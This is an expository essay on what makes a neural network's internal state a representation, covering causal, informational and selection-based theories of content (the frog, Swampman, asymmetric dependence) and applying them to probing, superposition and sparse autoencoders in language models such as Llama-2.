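# Representational Content in Deep Neural Networks: Causal-Informational Theories and Their Alternatives

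## What it takes for a network's internal state to represent something

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many layers of simple arithmetic and learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers often report that some part of a network represents something, such as the edge of an object in a photograph or the position of the pieces in a board game. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word "representation" only for an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. They have spent decades asking what makes a brain state a representation, and since about 2023 a growing number have asked the same about the internal states of language models.

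In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places to Meta's Llama-2 language models. They found directions in the models' internal activity along which the places line up by latitude and longitude. If the title is right, something inside Llama-2 represents where Los Angeles is. What would have to be true for it to do so?

### Networks and training

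A network consists of layers of units. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights stay the same after training, but the units' outputs change with the input. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation vector. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes the usual picture, in which a layer with n units defines an n-dimensional space and each activation vector is a point in it. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, so it can involve thousands of them. In Llama-2, the vectors hold between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

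Training sets the weights. Engineers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and run the network on a batch of examples. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. After many repetitions the loss is low. Nobody decides what a particular unit should respond to, so researchers have to investigate the trained network to find out.

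A language model trains on stretches of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict the next token. Llama-2 learned this way from about two trillion tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark studied the versions of it with no other training. Chatbots usually go through a further stage, fine-tuning, which pushes the model toward norms such as helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière attach considerable importance to this stage in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 Brains Blog post about their paper of the same name, because an answer's accuracy depends on the world and not just on what text tends to follow what.

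### Correlating and representing

The evidence for the city claim comes from a probe, a small model that predicts a property from activation vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each place name through Llama-2, saved the vector at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from that vector. They then tested the probe on places not used in the fitting. For the largest Llama-2 model, the predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variance in the true coordinates (R² = 0.91). A nonlinear probe did little better.

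The vectors correlate strongly with location, but correlation is not enough for representation. Smoke correlates with fire, yet it does not represent fire in the sense that matters here, because smoke cannot be wrong. If a theatre's smoke machine runs when nothing is burning, someone in the audience may make a mistake, but the smoke is not false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, uses the example of smoke and fire to introduce the long tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that for Fred Dretske, a founder of this tradition, information is factive, meaning that a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, no representation could be in error.

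Correlations with geography are also easy to find. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually occur near it. The only processing of a place name is averaging the vectors of its words, yet a linear probe recovers the coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, such as the many Springfields, reach 0.79. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 reaches 0.89 and 0.90 on the same places. Much of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country, and a predictor that is given only the country and outputs the average position of places there scores 0.96 or better. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the map-like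 layout of places to regularities in text, and finds that layout in both simple word vectors and large models.

A second check is more favorable to the original claim. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well the spelling of a place's name predicts its location. Counts of short letter sequences predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, but the Llama-2 probes do much better. For places in the world and in the United States, they close 63 to 77 percent of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score. For New York City, the probes show no clear advantage. Spelling alone yields 0.33 there, since many of the names contain boroughs or numbers. The published probe scores are 0.22 for the smallest model, which is below that baseline, and 0.36 for the largest, which is within its margin of error.

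Garg's baseline contains only the information in the input, so a model that beats it must be adding something it learned. Barenholtz's baseline contains what can be learned from word co-occurrence, and the model beats it by a smaller margin. Neither result shows that Llama-2 fails to represent location, and Barenholtz does not claim that it does. A state could correlate with geography only because of word associations, and the model could still use it as a map. But the results do show that a probe score alone cannot establish that the model uses the state this way.

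Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses what the probe finds. They therefore looked for single units whose weights resemble the probe's direction, and switched some of them off. Setting one such unit to zero made the smallest Llama-2 much worse at completing a sentence that places Mount Etna among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss on the word "Europe" rose by almost 2, which in the usual units means that its probability fell about sevenfold. This was one of the ten contexts where the loss rose most, so it shows that the unit matters in some contexts, but not how much it matters overall. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on the spatial states of two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and changed both their next-word predictions and their performance on a task that requires geography. These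 states look more like the electrical signal in a smoke detector, which the detector uses to trigger its alarm, than like smoke drifting over a field, which carries information that no system uses.

### Vehicle and content

If a network's internal states play the role required of representations, we still need to identify what philosophers call the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. In Llama-2, the vehicle might be the position of an activation vector along two directions, and the content might be the location of a city.

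Research on the inner workings of networks often blurs this distinction. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from influential papers that use the word "feature" both for parts of a network, which weights connect, and for things in the world, such as a dog's snout. "Representation" is also ambiguous. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that machine-learning researchers sometimes apply it to any intermediate pattern of activation, whatever its role. In that loose sense the city claim is trivial, because Llama-2 has a "representation" of every string it is given. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a special issue of the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, find a marked lack of agreement about the term across psychology, neuroscience and AI. Two contributors to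 the issue, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, argue that the concept used in AI is fundamentally different from the ones used in cognitive science and in the philosophy of science, where the representations are scientific models.

Identifying a vehicle does not settle what it represents. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized this problem. Llama-2 might have a separate yes-or-no state for whether a place is in each country, and no other geographical information. A probe could then assign each state the average latitude of its country, add up the results, and produce a decent map. In that case the model would represent countries, but the map would exist only in the probe.

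To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe without any places from one country, then had it locate that country's towns. They measured the error for each town as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true position than the town's own prediction was, so guessing scores 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error for the largest model from 0.071 to 0.164, still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own geographical coordinates, which the probe has to learn to convert into ours. Barenholtz left out whole continents, and every probe, whether on Llama-2 or on word vectors, did worse than always guessing the average position of the missing places. That could mean that there is no map,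 or only that the conversion does not extend to the missing continents.

Location has rivals besides country. The unit that matters for "Europe" might represent a continent, or the kind of sentence in which the word appears. Iwan Williams raised the general worry in an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, asking whether a language model's states represent grapefruits and governments or merely words and syntactic structures.

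### Five criteria

The city case suggests what anyone who says that a network's state represents something should be able to show. Five criteria cover it.

1. Information: the state correlates with the condition it represents, because of causal links between them. Without this, any match between the two would be luck.
2. Use: the network draws on that correlation in performing some task. Otherwise the representation is there only for the researcher with the probe.
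3. Possible misrepresentation: the state can have a content that does not fit the facts. This is what smoke lacks.
4. Determinate content: something makes the state about one condition and not about the others that accompany it. If nothing does, "it represents latitude" is no better supported than "it represents vocabulary".
5. Identifiable vehicle: one can say which item in the network carries the content. Nobody can test a claim about a state that nobody can find.

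The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation in 2023, along with ways to test for them using probes and interventions. Under her use criterion, a system represents a property for the purpose of performing a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representations to tasks makes claims about them much less general, and so less useful in explanations. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, which Harding included because she holds that representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. The paper argues that neither explains anything by itself, so criteria for diagnosing representations need not include misrepresentation.

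That reply may be right about explanation, but another reason to keep the criterion is that it distinguishes content from correlation. In the city case, half of the probe's guesses from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 miss by more than about 760 kilometres. When a guess puts a town in the wrong place, the model may be wrong, the probe may have misread the model, or the state may have no content precise enough to be wrong. Choosing between these explanations requires an account of where the state is supposed to put the town, which a correlation does not supply, however strong it is.

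Coelho Mollo and Millière give their own list. They write that any good theory of meaning for networks should distinguish genuine content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the relevant vehicles, and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them. Error and vehicles are also among the five criteria. The use and misrepresentation criteria together cover the requirement about correlation. The requirement about intervention is a stricter version of the use criterion, which requires only that the network's performance draw on the state. A theory that meets the intervention requirement would also let a researcher work out from the content what a change to the state will do.

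Two of the five criteria, determinate content and information, are not among the four demands. The post does, however, raise the possibility that networks have contents that match no human concept, which would make determinacy hard to check. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat information as part of the answer to what content is, not as a condition that every answer must meet. This seems fairer when comparing theories, since some try to do without information and should not fail for that reason alone.

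A state could meet all five criteria in a system that understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that having internal states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. If the city claim is true, Llama-2 contains something that can be right or wrong about where Los Angeles is, but it would still be an open question whether Llama-2 has a mind that can know where the city is.

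### Three options

In *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a talk at the same 2026 meeting, Coelho Mollo summarised the standard account of what makes a state a representation in biological cognition. Philosophers disagree about the details, but they widely agree that representations are physical states that stand in causal-informational relations to the world, and that natural selection gave these states the function of carrying information about it. He sees three options for networks: the existing theories apply unchanged, they apply with important changes, or networks need a substantially different theory.

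He thinks the theories are unlikely to apply unchanged. Most of the networks in question have no direct contact with the world, only with texts and pictures that people made, and it is unclear whether their training is the right kind of selection. He finds it plausible that the theories apply with changes, but leaves open how large those changes would be and whether they are tenable.

A new theory of representation that relies on causal-informational relations and selection may turn out to be a modified version of the standard account. If it relies on something fundamentally different, it may fall outside the explanatory practice of cognitive science, and researchers who borrowed methods from that science to study networks would then have less reason to trust the results.

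## How causal, informational and selection-based theories fix content

Philosophers first tried to explain content with information or causes alone. Because they met difficulties, most of them added the other half of the standard account, functions that come from a history of selection.

A common test case is the frog. When something small and dark moves across its field of view, cells in its visual system fire (response R) and its tongue darts out. In a pond the object is often a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a pellet thrown by an experimenter. Does R represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing? Is R wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet?

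### Information as probability

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave a strict definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k stands for what the receiver already knows. For someone who knows that a chess opponent's knight must be on one of two squares, a signal that rules out one square also carries the information that the knight is on the other. A theory of where content comes from cannot presuppose a receiver with knowledge, however. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, the definition therefore needed a change before it could serve as a basis for content. In the changed version, R carries the information that S obtains only if P(S | R) = 1, given certain background conditions.

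The connection must also be lawful. The thermometer in Dretske's room carries information about the temperature there, but not about the temperature of another room that happens to be equally warm, because a change in that other room would not have changed the reading.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that each of two conditions holds, by making each 91 percent probable, but not the information that both hold, because the probability of both could be only 82 percent. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C makes B 91 percent probable and B makes A 91 percent probable, C may make A only about 83 percent probable. Finally, any lower threshold looks arbitrary. For example, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even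 though the probability that it is red is 94 percent.

Hardly any signal would carry information if every conceivable mishap counted against it, since the spring in a gauge can always break. Dretske answers that signals carry information only relative to fixed "channel conditions", and he assigns a probability of zero to mishaps that would violate them. He concedes that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

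For the frog, a lot depends on that choice. Suppose a fly is present on 20 percent of occasions, and that R occurs on 90 percent of the occasions with a fly and 10 percent of those without one. Then

P(fly | R) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

R more than triples the probability of a fly, but it fails Dretske's condition. It would meet the condition if we treated pellets and other lures as mishaps that the channel conditions exclude, because the 10 percent would become zero and the 0.69 would become 1. But then we would need a reason to exclude pellets and keep flies, and that reason could not be that R is about flies.

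Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's work, thought the demand for certainty mistaken, though not fatal to the general plan. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks for much less. One thing's being F carries correlational information about another's being G if it makes any difference to the probability:

P(G | F) ≠ P(G).

A system can exploit a correlation only if the correlation holds in the same direction throughout some region, and for a single underlying reason. In Shea's example, a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and the same shade on leaves happens to be a sign of a plant toxin. Someone who learns to avoid green meat and then avoids green leaves is right only by accident.

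R could easily pass this test, and a frog could survive by relying on R. If a fly is worth v to the frog and a snap takes effort c, snapping at random is worthwhile only when v is more than 5c, while snapping when R occurs is worthwhile when v is more than about 1.4c. Much weaker correlations can also be useful, as when a sign only slightly raises the probability that a predator is present.

The weaker definition loses Dretske's guarantees about conjunctions and chains. He needed them partly because he also defined knowledge as belief caused by information. A theory of content can probably do without them, since a state could be about flies without being good enough evidence for anyone to know that a fly is there.

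### Too many candidates

On either definition, R carries information about too many things. Suppose that only flies and pellets cause the firings. Then P(fly or pellet | R) = 1, so R meets even Dretske's condition for carrying the information that there is a fly or a pellet. A disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts. If content were whatever causes a state, each apparent mistake would add another item to the content, and the frog that swallows a pellet would have made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave its best-known formulation in 1984. It also applies to people. If Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat, a crude causal theory implies that her belief means "a cat or a small fox" and is true.

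Another difficulty is deciding whether R represents a near cause or a distant one. Reflected light, an image on the retina and activity in other cells all come between the fly and R. All of these correlate with R, and the nearer ones usually correlate more strongly. A theory on which R represents whatever correlates with it most strongly would therefore imply that R represents something inside the frog.

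Dretske illustrated this problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to the sediment with little oxygen where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. If the magnets indicate low-oxygen sediment, they were in error, but if they indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked correctly.

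One possible repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two problems with this, using the example of a state that dogs cause and that foxes sometimes cause in the dark. In good light, foxes may no longer cause the state, but an image on the retina still does, so the repair does not exclude causes nearer than the dog. It is also unclear why the state should still mean "dog" in the dark, when both dogs and foxes cause it.

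Dretske used learning to explain false belief. A child who learns what birds are, from examples and feedback, develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. If an airplane later activates the structure, the child has a false belief, because the structure developed to encode information about birds. Fodor replied that learning has no clear end, and that an airplane passing just before the end of training might have activated the structure too, so we could equally say that the child had learned "bird or airplane". The theory can't rule this out by appealing to the fact that the teacher meant "bird", because that would use content to explain content.

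### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed a solution that needs neither functions nor a learning period. Foxes cause the dog state only because dogs do, he thought, whereas dogs would cause it even if foxes did not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state means "dog" if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
2. whenever something else causes the state, its doing so depends on the law about dogs, and the law about dogs does not depend on it in return;
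3. the dependence holds at a single time, so it does not matter which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes them salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation does not mean "food". Together, the three conditions rule out "dog or fox" as the state's content. The law that dogs or foxes cause the state depends on the law that dogs cause it, which could still hold if foxes did not cause the state.

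The main objection is that only meaning seems to produce this asymmetry. The state is a pattern of brain activity, and many things should be able to cause it independently, so it is unclear why foxes should be able to cause it only because dogs can. Saying that the state means "dog" and that people mistake foxes for dogs assumes the meaning that Fodor's theory was supposed to explain. An electrode could also set off almost any brain state whether or not dogs did, which would violate condition 2 in nearly every case.

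The frog is an especially awkward case for Fodor. It responds to flies and pellets because both are small, dark and moving. Any change to the frog that stopped it from responding to one would also stop it from responding to the other, so the two responses depend on each other. Worse, if all the frog's information about flies comes through one kind of retinal image, R meets Fodor's conditions for meaning that image. Changing how flies look would stop them from causing R while the image could still cause it, but breaking the connection between the image and R would also stop flies from causing R.

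### How a function makes error possible

Selection-based theories appeal to the difference between what a thing does and what it is for. On the usual view, an organ's function is what organs of that type did in the past that led natural selection to preserve them. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function. "Function" here describes the organ's history and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

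Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can occur when what it is supposed to indicate is absent. He compared this to blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information. The ink still means water where a careless mapmaker has used it for dry land. Brains have no mapmaker, so selection or learning has to give their states functions.

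This makes error possible, but it does not determine what counts as an error. The bacteria's magnets helped their ancestors follow the magnetic field and so reach oxygen-free sediment, and selection favoured both effects. The frog's visual system responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, feed and leave offspring. All of these steps helped the mechanism survive. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea each developed a theory of which part of this chain fixes content, and their answers differ.

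### Millikan: what the consumer needs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. In a beaver colony, the producer is the beaver that slaps its tail on the water, and the consumers are the beavers that dive for cover. In the frog, the visual system produces R, and the mechanism that launches the tongue consumes it.

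Selection preserved the consumer because it supplied the frog's ancestors with food. To find R's content, we ask what R had to correspond to in the world when the consumer succeeded in doing this, and the answer is food within reach. So R means something like "frog food here now", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

The correspondence must have held often enough for the consumer to benefit, but it need not be reliable, so a rate of 0.69 would be plenty. It must also be systematic. In a honeybee dance, two seconds of waggling straight up might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, and the same rule maps other dances to other places. A dance at an angle no bee has used before therefore also has content.

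Critics argue that this makes contents too specific. A diseased fly or a nearby crow could also have ruined the meal, so perhaps R means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific message only if it were sensitive to signs of infection or crows, and it is not. Her reply seems sensible, but it gives the producer a larger role in fixing content than her earlier writings suggest, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether it departs from her original view.

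### Neander: what the producer responds to

Neander's theory fixes content by the functions of the system that produces a representation. A sensory system has the function of responding to something if selection favoured the system partly because that thing caused it to enter a certain state. The state then represents its cause. Nutritional value never caused the frog's visual system to do anything, so selection cannot have favoured the system for responding to it. Small, dark, moving things did cause R, so on this theory R represents a small, dark, moving thing.

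A further clause determines whether the content is a near or a distant cause. The frog's visual system responds both to patterns of light and to the things that reflect the light. It responds to the things by responding to the light, not the other way round. If selection favoured the response to the light because it was a means of responding to the things, the content is the more distant cause.

On Neander's theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual error. But R can still be wrong. Frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and then R occurs without anything small, dark and moving to cause it. Neander argued that these are the contents vision science needs, because it explains how animals detect the visible features of objects before it explains how they recognise what the objects are good for.

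The theory covers only sensory and perceptual states. It could not cover all mental states, because some, such as thoughts about tomorrow, are not caused by what they represent. Some critics doubt that it works even for perception, because animals judge distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it.

A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski separates the two theories more sharply than the frog does. Imaginary creatures called kimus acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red. They enjoy seeing it, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Neander's theory, the kimus' new state represents red. On Millikan's, it represents something like "fewer snorfs this way", even in kimus that have never met a snorf and could not recognise one. Pietroski points out that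 a red flag in a crowd of snorfs would bring the kimus running. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory, and asks how a tortoise could represent food at all if animals could represent only the properties that affect their senses.

### Shea: what explains success

Shea agrees with Millikan that success matters but does not require a separate consumer. Connections in a brain run forward, backward and sideways, and often no single part takes in representations and produces behaviour. His theory begins with the tasks of the whole system. He calls an outcome a task function if the system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if it has been stabilised by evolution, by learning from feedback, or by contributing to the survival of the individual organism. He also counts deliberate design, but sets it aside as a source of original content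 because it depends on the designer's own mental states.

Content comes from the relations between internal states and the world that explain how the system achieves its task functions. These relations can be correlations or structural correspondences. A correlation must explain this directly to fix content.

Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a bench to a charging point. One internal register, r, correlates with the machine's position, and another, t, correlates with the charger's position. The machine computes the difference, δ = t − r, and uses it to set the velocity of its wheels. If light fades steadily along the bench, r also correlates with brightness. But that correlation helps explain how the machine reaches the charger only when we add that brightness correlates with position, so r represents position. If noise disturbs r and the machine stops in the wrong place,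 the error in r explains the failure.

The same reasoning applies to the frog. R's correlation with flies explains how frogs get fed, whereas its correlation with small dark things does so only if we add that small dark things in ponds tend to be nutritious. "Something worth eating" would be too broad, since the frog has other internal states for other prey. But nothing settles whether R represents flies as a biological group or flying nutritious objects. Shea therefore says that R represents something "flyish" at a certain place, and regards the remaining vagueness as appropriate for such a simple system.

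The three theories give different verdicts on what the frog's state gets right:

| What sets off R | Millikan: frog food | Neander: something small, dark and moving | Shea: something flyish |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A dark pellet with no food value | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| A small, dark, edible grub crawling past | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| A fly with no food value | Wrong | Correct | No definite answer |
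| An experimenter's hand, in a brain-damaged frog | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

More facts about frogs might not settle this disagreement, because much of it is about what content is for. If we want to explain how the visual system sorts its inputs, Neander's answer seems best. If we want to explain why snapping at flies succeeds and snapping at pellets fails, Millikan's and Shea's answers are better, although Neander could explain the failure by pointing out that the small dark thing was not food. A similar choice arises for the states of Llama-2 that correlate with the locations of cities. Text causes these states, but the locations may help explain the model's success.

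### Swampman

All three theories make content depend on the past. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, talks and behaves as Davidson would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection, his brain has no functions, and on the standard theories he has no beliefs. Many people find this hard to accept.

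Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong. Someone in 1700 might have thought there could be water without H2O, and would have been mistaken about the nature of water. We may be similarly mistaken about what it takes to have a belief. David Papineau replies that the theory describes what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that calling the creature fictitious does not solve the problem, and offers a version of the objection that does not need a fictitious creature.

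Shea accepts that a simple system that came together by chance would have no contents at first, and argues that this is the right result. One such system, Catcher, might reliably catch moving objects, while another, Misser, just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that the objects glance off its hand. Suppose an accident then makes Catcher behave like Misser. Without a history, there is no answer to whether Catcher is failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one, so there is no success or failure for content to explain. Once Catcher has benefited from catching things, or feedback has reinforced its catching, a later change can count as a fault.

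This reply greatly reduces the problem. The necessary history can be short, and Shea limits the claim to simple systems and to the parts of minds below conscious thought. He leaves open the possibility that a duplicate human would have contentful thoughts from the start. However, the argument depends on the assumption that the purpose of content is to explain success and failure. Someone who uses content mainly to explain how a system processes its inputs may not be persuaded, because the duplicate processes them exactly as the original does.

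Other philosophers define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction, although the population that determines what is regular may include past members. On Nanay's view, Swampman's states could have content immediately.

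Shea has two objections to defining functions by their future benefits. First, almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances, and it is hard to say which circumstances count without mentioning those in which the organism's ancestors evolved. Second, a future benefit cannot explain why the organism behaves as it does now, whereas a past benefit can. Dropping benefits and defining success as whatever a system reliably does would not help. A guided missile that misrepresents its own position, and so always lands a kilometre north of its target, would then count as succeeding every time.

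These objections show that, in the standard account, history both limits the number of functions and explains why the system has the states it has, and that a replacement for history would have to do both. They do not show that every ahistorical theory must fail.

### What the standard account requires

With the differences between the theories set aside, the standard account comes to this. An internal state R of a system represents a condition C if:

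1. R is an identifiable state that affects what the system does;
2. causal links in the system's environment make R a sign of C, so that P(C | R) > P(C) where the system acquired its functions;
3. this relation between R and C helps to explain why evolution, learning or a similar process preserved R, or the mechanisms that produce and use it.

R misrepresents when it occurs and C does not obtain. This formula is a simplification, since Neander requires C to have caused R, Millikan emphasizes correspondence, and Shea allows structural correspondence to replace correlation. It also allows more than one choice of C, as the frog example shows. If C is a fly, 31 percent of the occurrences of R in the numerical example are errors. For a neural network, conditions 1 and 2 concern the trained system and its connections to the world, but condition 3 concerns how the system came to be that way, and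 can hold only if training is the right kind of selection.

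## Which parts of a network could carry content

The standard account starts from an internal state R, such as the firing of cells in the frog's visual system. Llama-2 has no obvious equivalent, because every layer produces thousands of numbers for every token, and any group of them, or any quantity calculated from them, is a candidate for R.

Many differences among these numbers may not affect the network's processing. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, identify vehicles by the properties a system is sensitive to. In a digital computer, the vehicles are voltage ranges, because the circuits treat all voltages within a range alike.

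Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, set further requirements. A way of picking out a network's vehicles should capture part of the mechanism by which the network performs its task, and should help explain why it can handle examples that were not in its training data. It should also not depend on the exact weights and activations, so that the same vehicles can occur in two networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights. Such networks usually end up with very different weights and activations.

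### Units, whole vectors and clusters

A single unit is the easiest candidate to find and switch off. As Williams and colleagues recount, early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units encode attributes such as red or a vertical edge. There is also a structural reason to treat units as candidates in some parts of a network, where each unit passes its own summed input through a fixed nonlinear function. But the layers of a model like Llama-2 pass information through the residual stream, a running total for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream itself does not single out individual units, because one could rotate all its vectors, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs from different unit values.

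The usual way to interpret a single unit is to look for what its most activating inputs have in common. Shea objected that the answer is often a complicated disjunction, which rarely matches anything in another network trained on the same task. *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation* describes the alternative, distributed representation, in which many units together represent a concept and none of them is a representation by itself.

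The whole activation vector contains everything a layer passes on, but it is too specific. Different texts rarely produce exactly the same vector, and a state that occurs only once cannot be a reliable sign of anything. A vector also carries many things at once. At the last token of "Los Angeles", it might carry the city's location, the fact that this is a name, and the language of the text. An analysis of whole vectors can therefore miss what only a few components carry. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) looked for information about who acts on whom both in the pattern across all of a layer's units and in separate attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

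Shea proposed that content is carried by the clusters into which training tends to sort a layer's activation vectors, rather than by single units or exact vectors. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s, learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its training specified only individual sounds, but the vectors in its middle layer formed one cluster for vowels and another for consonants. Closeness affects processing because nearby vectors give the next layer similar inputs, whatever the weights are. New examples often fall into existing clusters. Shea argued that this explains why the network classifies them correctly, provided that they share a relevant property with the training examples in the same cluster. If a new example falls into the cluster without having that property, the network misrepresents it.

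Clusters suit networks that sort things into kinds. They suit latitude less well, because latitude varies continuously and the vectors for cities may have no gaps between them. Shea allows for a finer level of description where later layers respond to differences within a cluster, but then the cluster is no longer the only vehicle. Combinations of features are a bigger problem. Ten independent yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and if each combination had its own cluster, the clusters could not explain how a network handles a combination that never occurred in training.

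### Directions and superposition

Directions deal with combinations more economically. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network gives each feature (here, a property of the input) its own direction, and adds up the directions of the features that are present:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where h is the activation vector, dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i. If the directions are at right angles, a later layer can recover each strength by taking the dot product of h and dᵢ, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Ten features then need ten directions instead of 1,024 clusters, and a new combination is just a new sum.

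The weak form of the hypothesis is that networks represent many features this way, and the strong form is that they represent everything this way. The probes for latitude and longitude support the weak form, as do experiments in which adding a direction to a model's vectors changes its output in the expected way. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat such directions as the basis of a kind of conceptual understanding, because a single direction can connect the different forms in which something appears. The strong form is much harder to support, since successful cases do not show that networks never represent features in other ways.

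A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. The idea of superposition is that networks store more features than this by using directions that are almost at right angles, at the cost of some interference. A small example, with much more interference than a real network would have, stores three features in two units by placing their directions 120 degrees apart:

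d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

| Features present | Activation vector | Dot product with d₁ | With d₂ | With d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer recovers a single feature perfectly if it sets negative values to zero. When two features are present, it recovers only those two, at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only 0.7 percent of inputs.

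Neither unit in this example is the vehicle of any one feature. The first unit has the value −0.5 whether feature 2 or feature 3 is present. The vector does not determine which features are present either, because feature 1 at strength 1 produces (1, 0), and so do the three features together at strengths 2, 1 and 1. To prefer the first interpretation, we have to assume that few features are active at a time.

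### What sparse autoencoders find

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use that assumption to search for directions. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on another network's activation vectors. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give its general form as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step uses learned parameters W_enc and b_enc to turn the vector h into a long list z of feature strengths, and the function σ makes most of them zero and the rest positive. The second step rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions, the columns of W_dec, plus a fixed offset b_dec. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², and some designs add a penalty for using too many features. Each column of W_dec is a proposed vehicle, and researchers usually guess its content from the texts that activate it.

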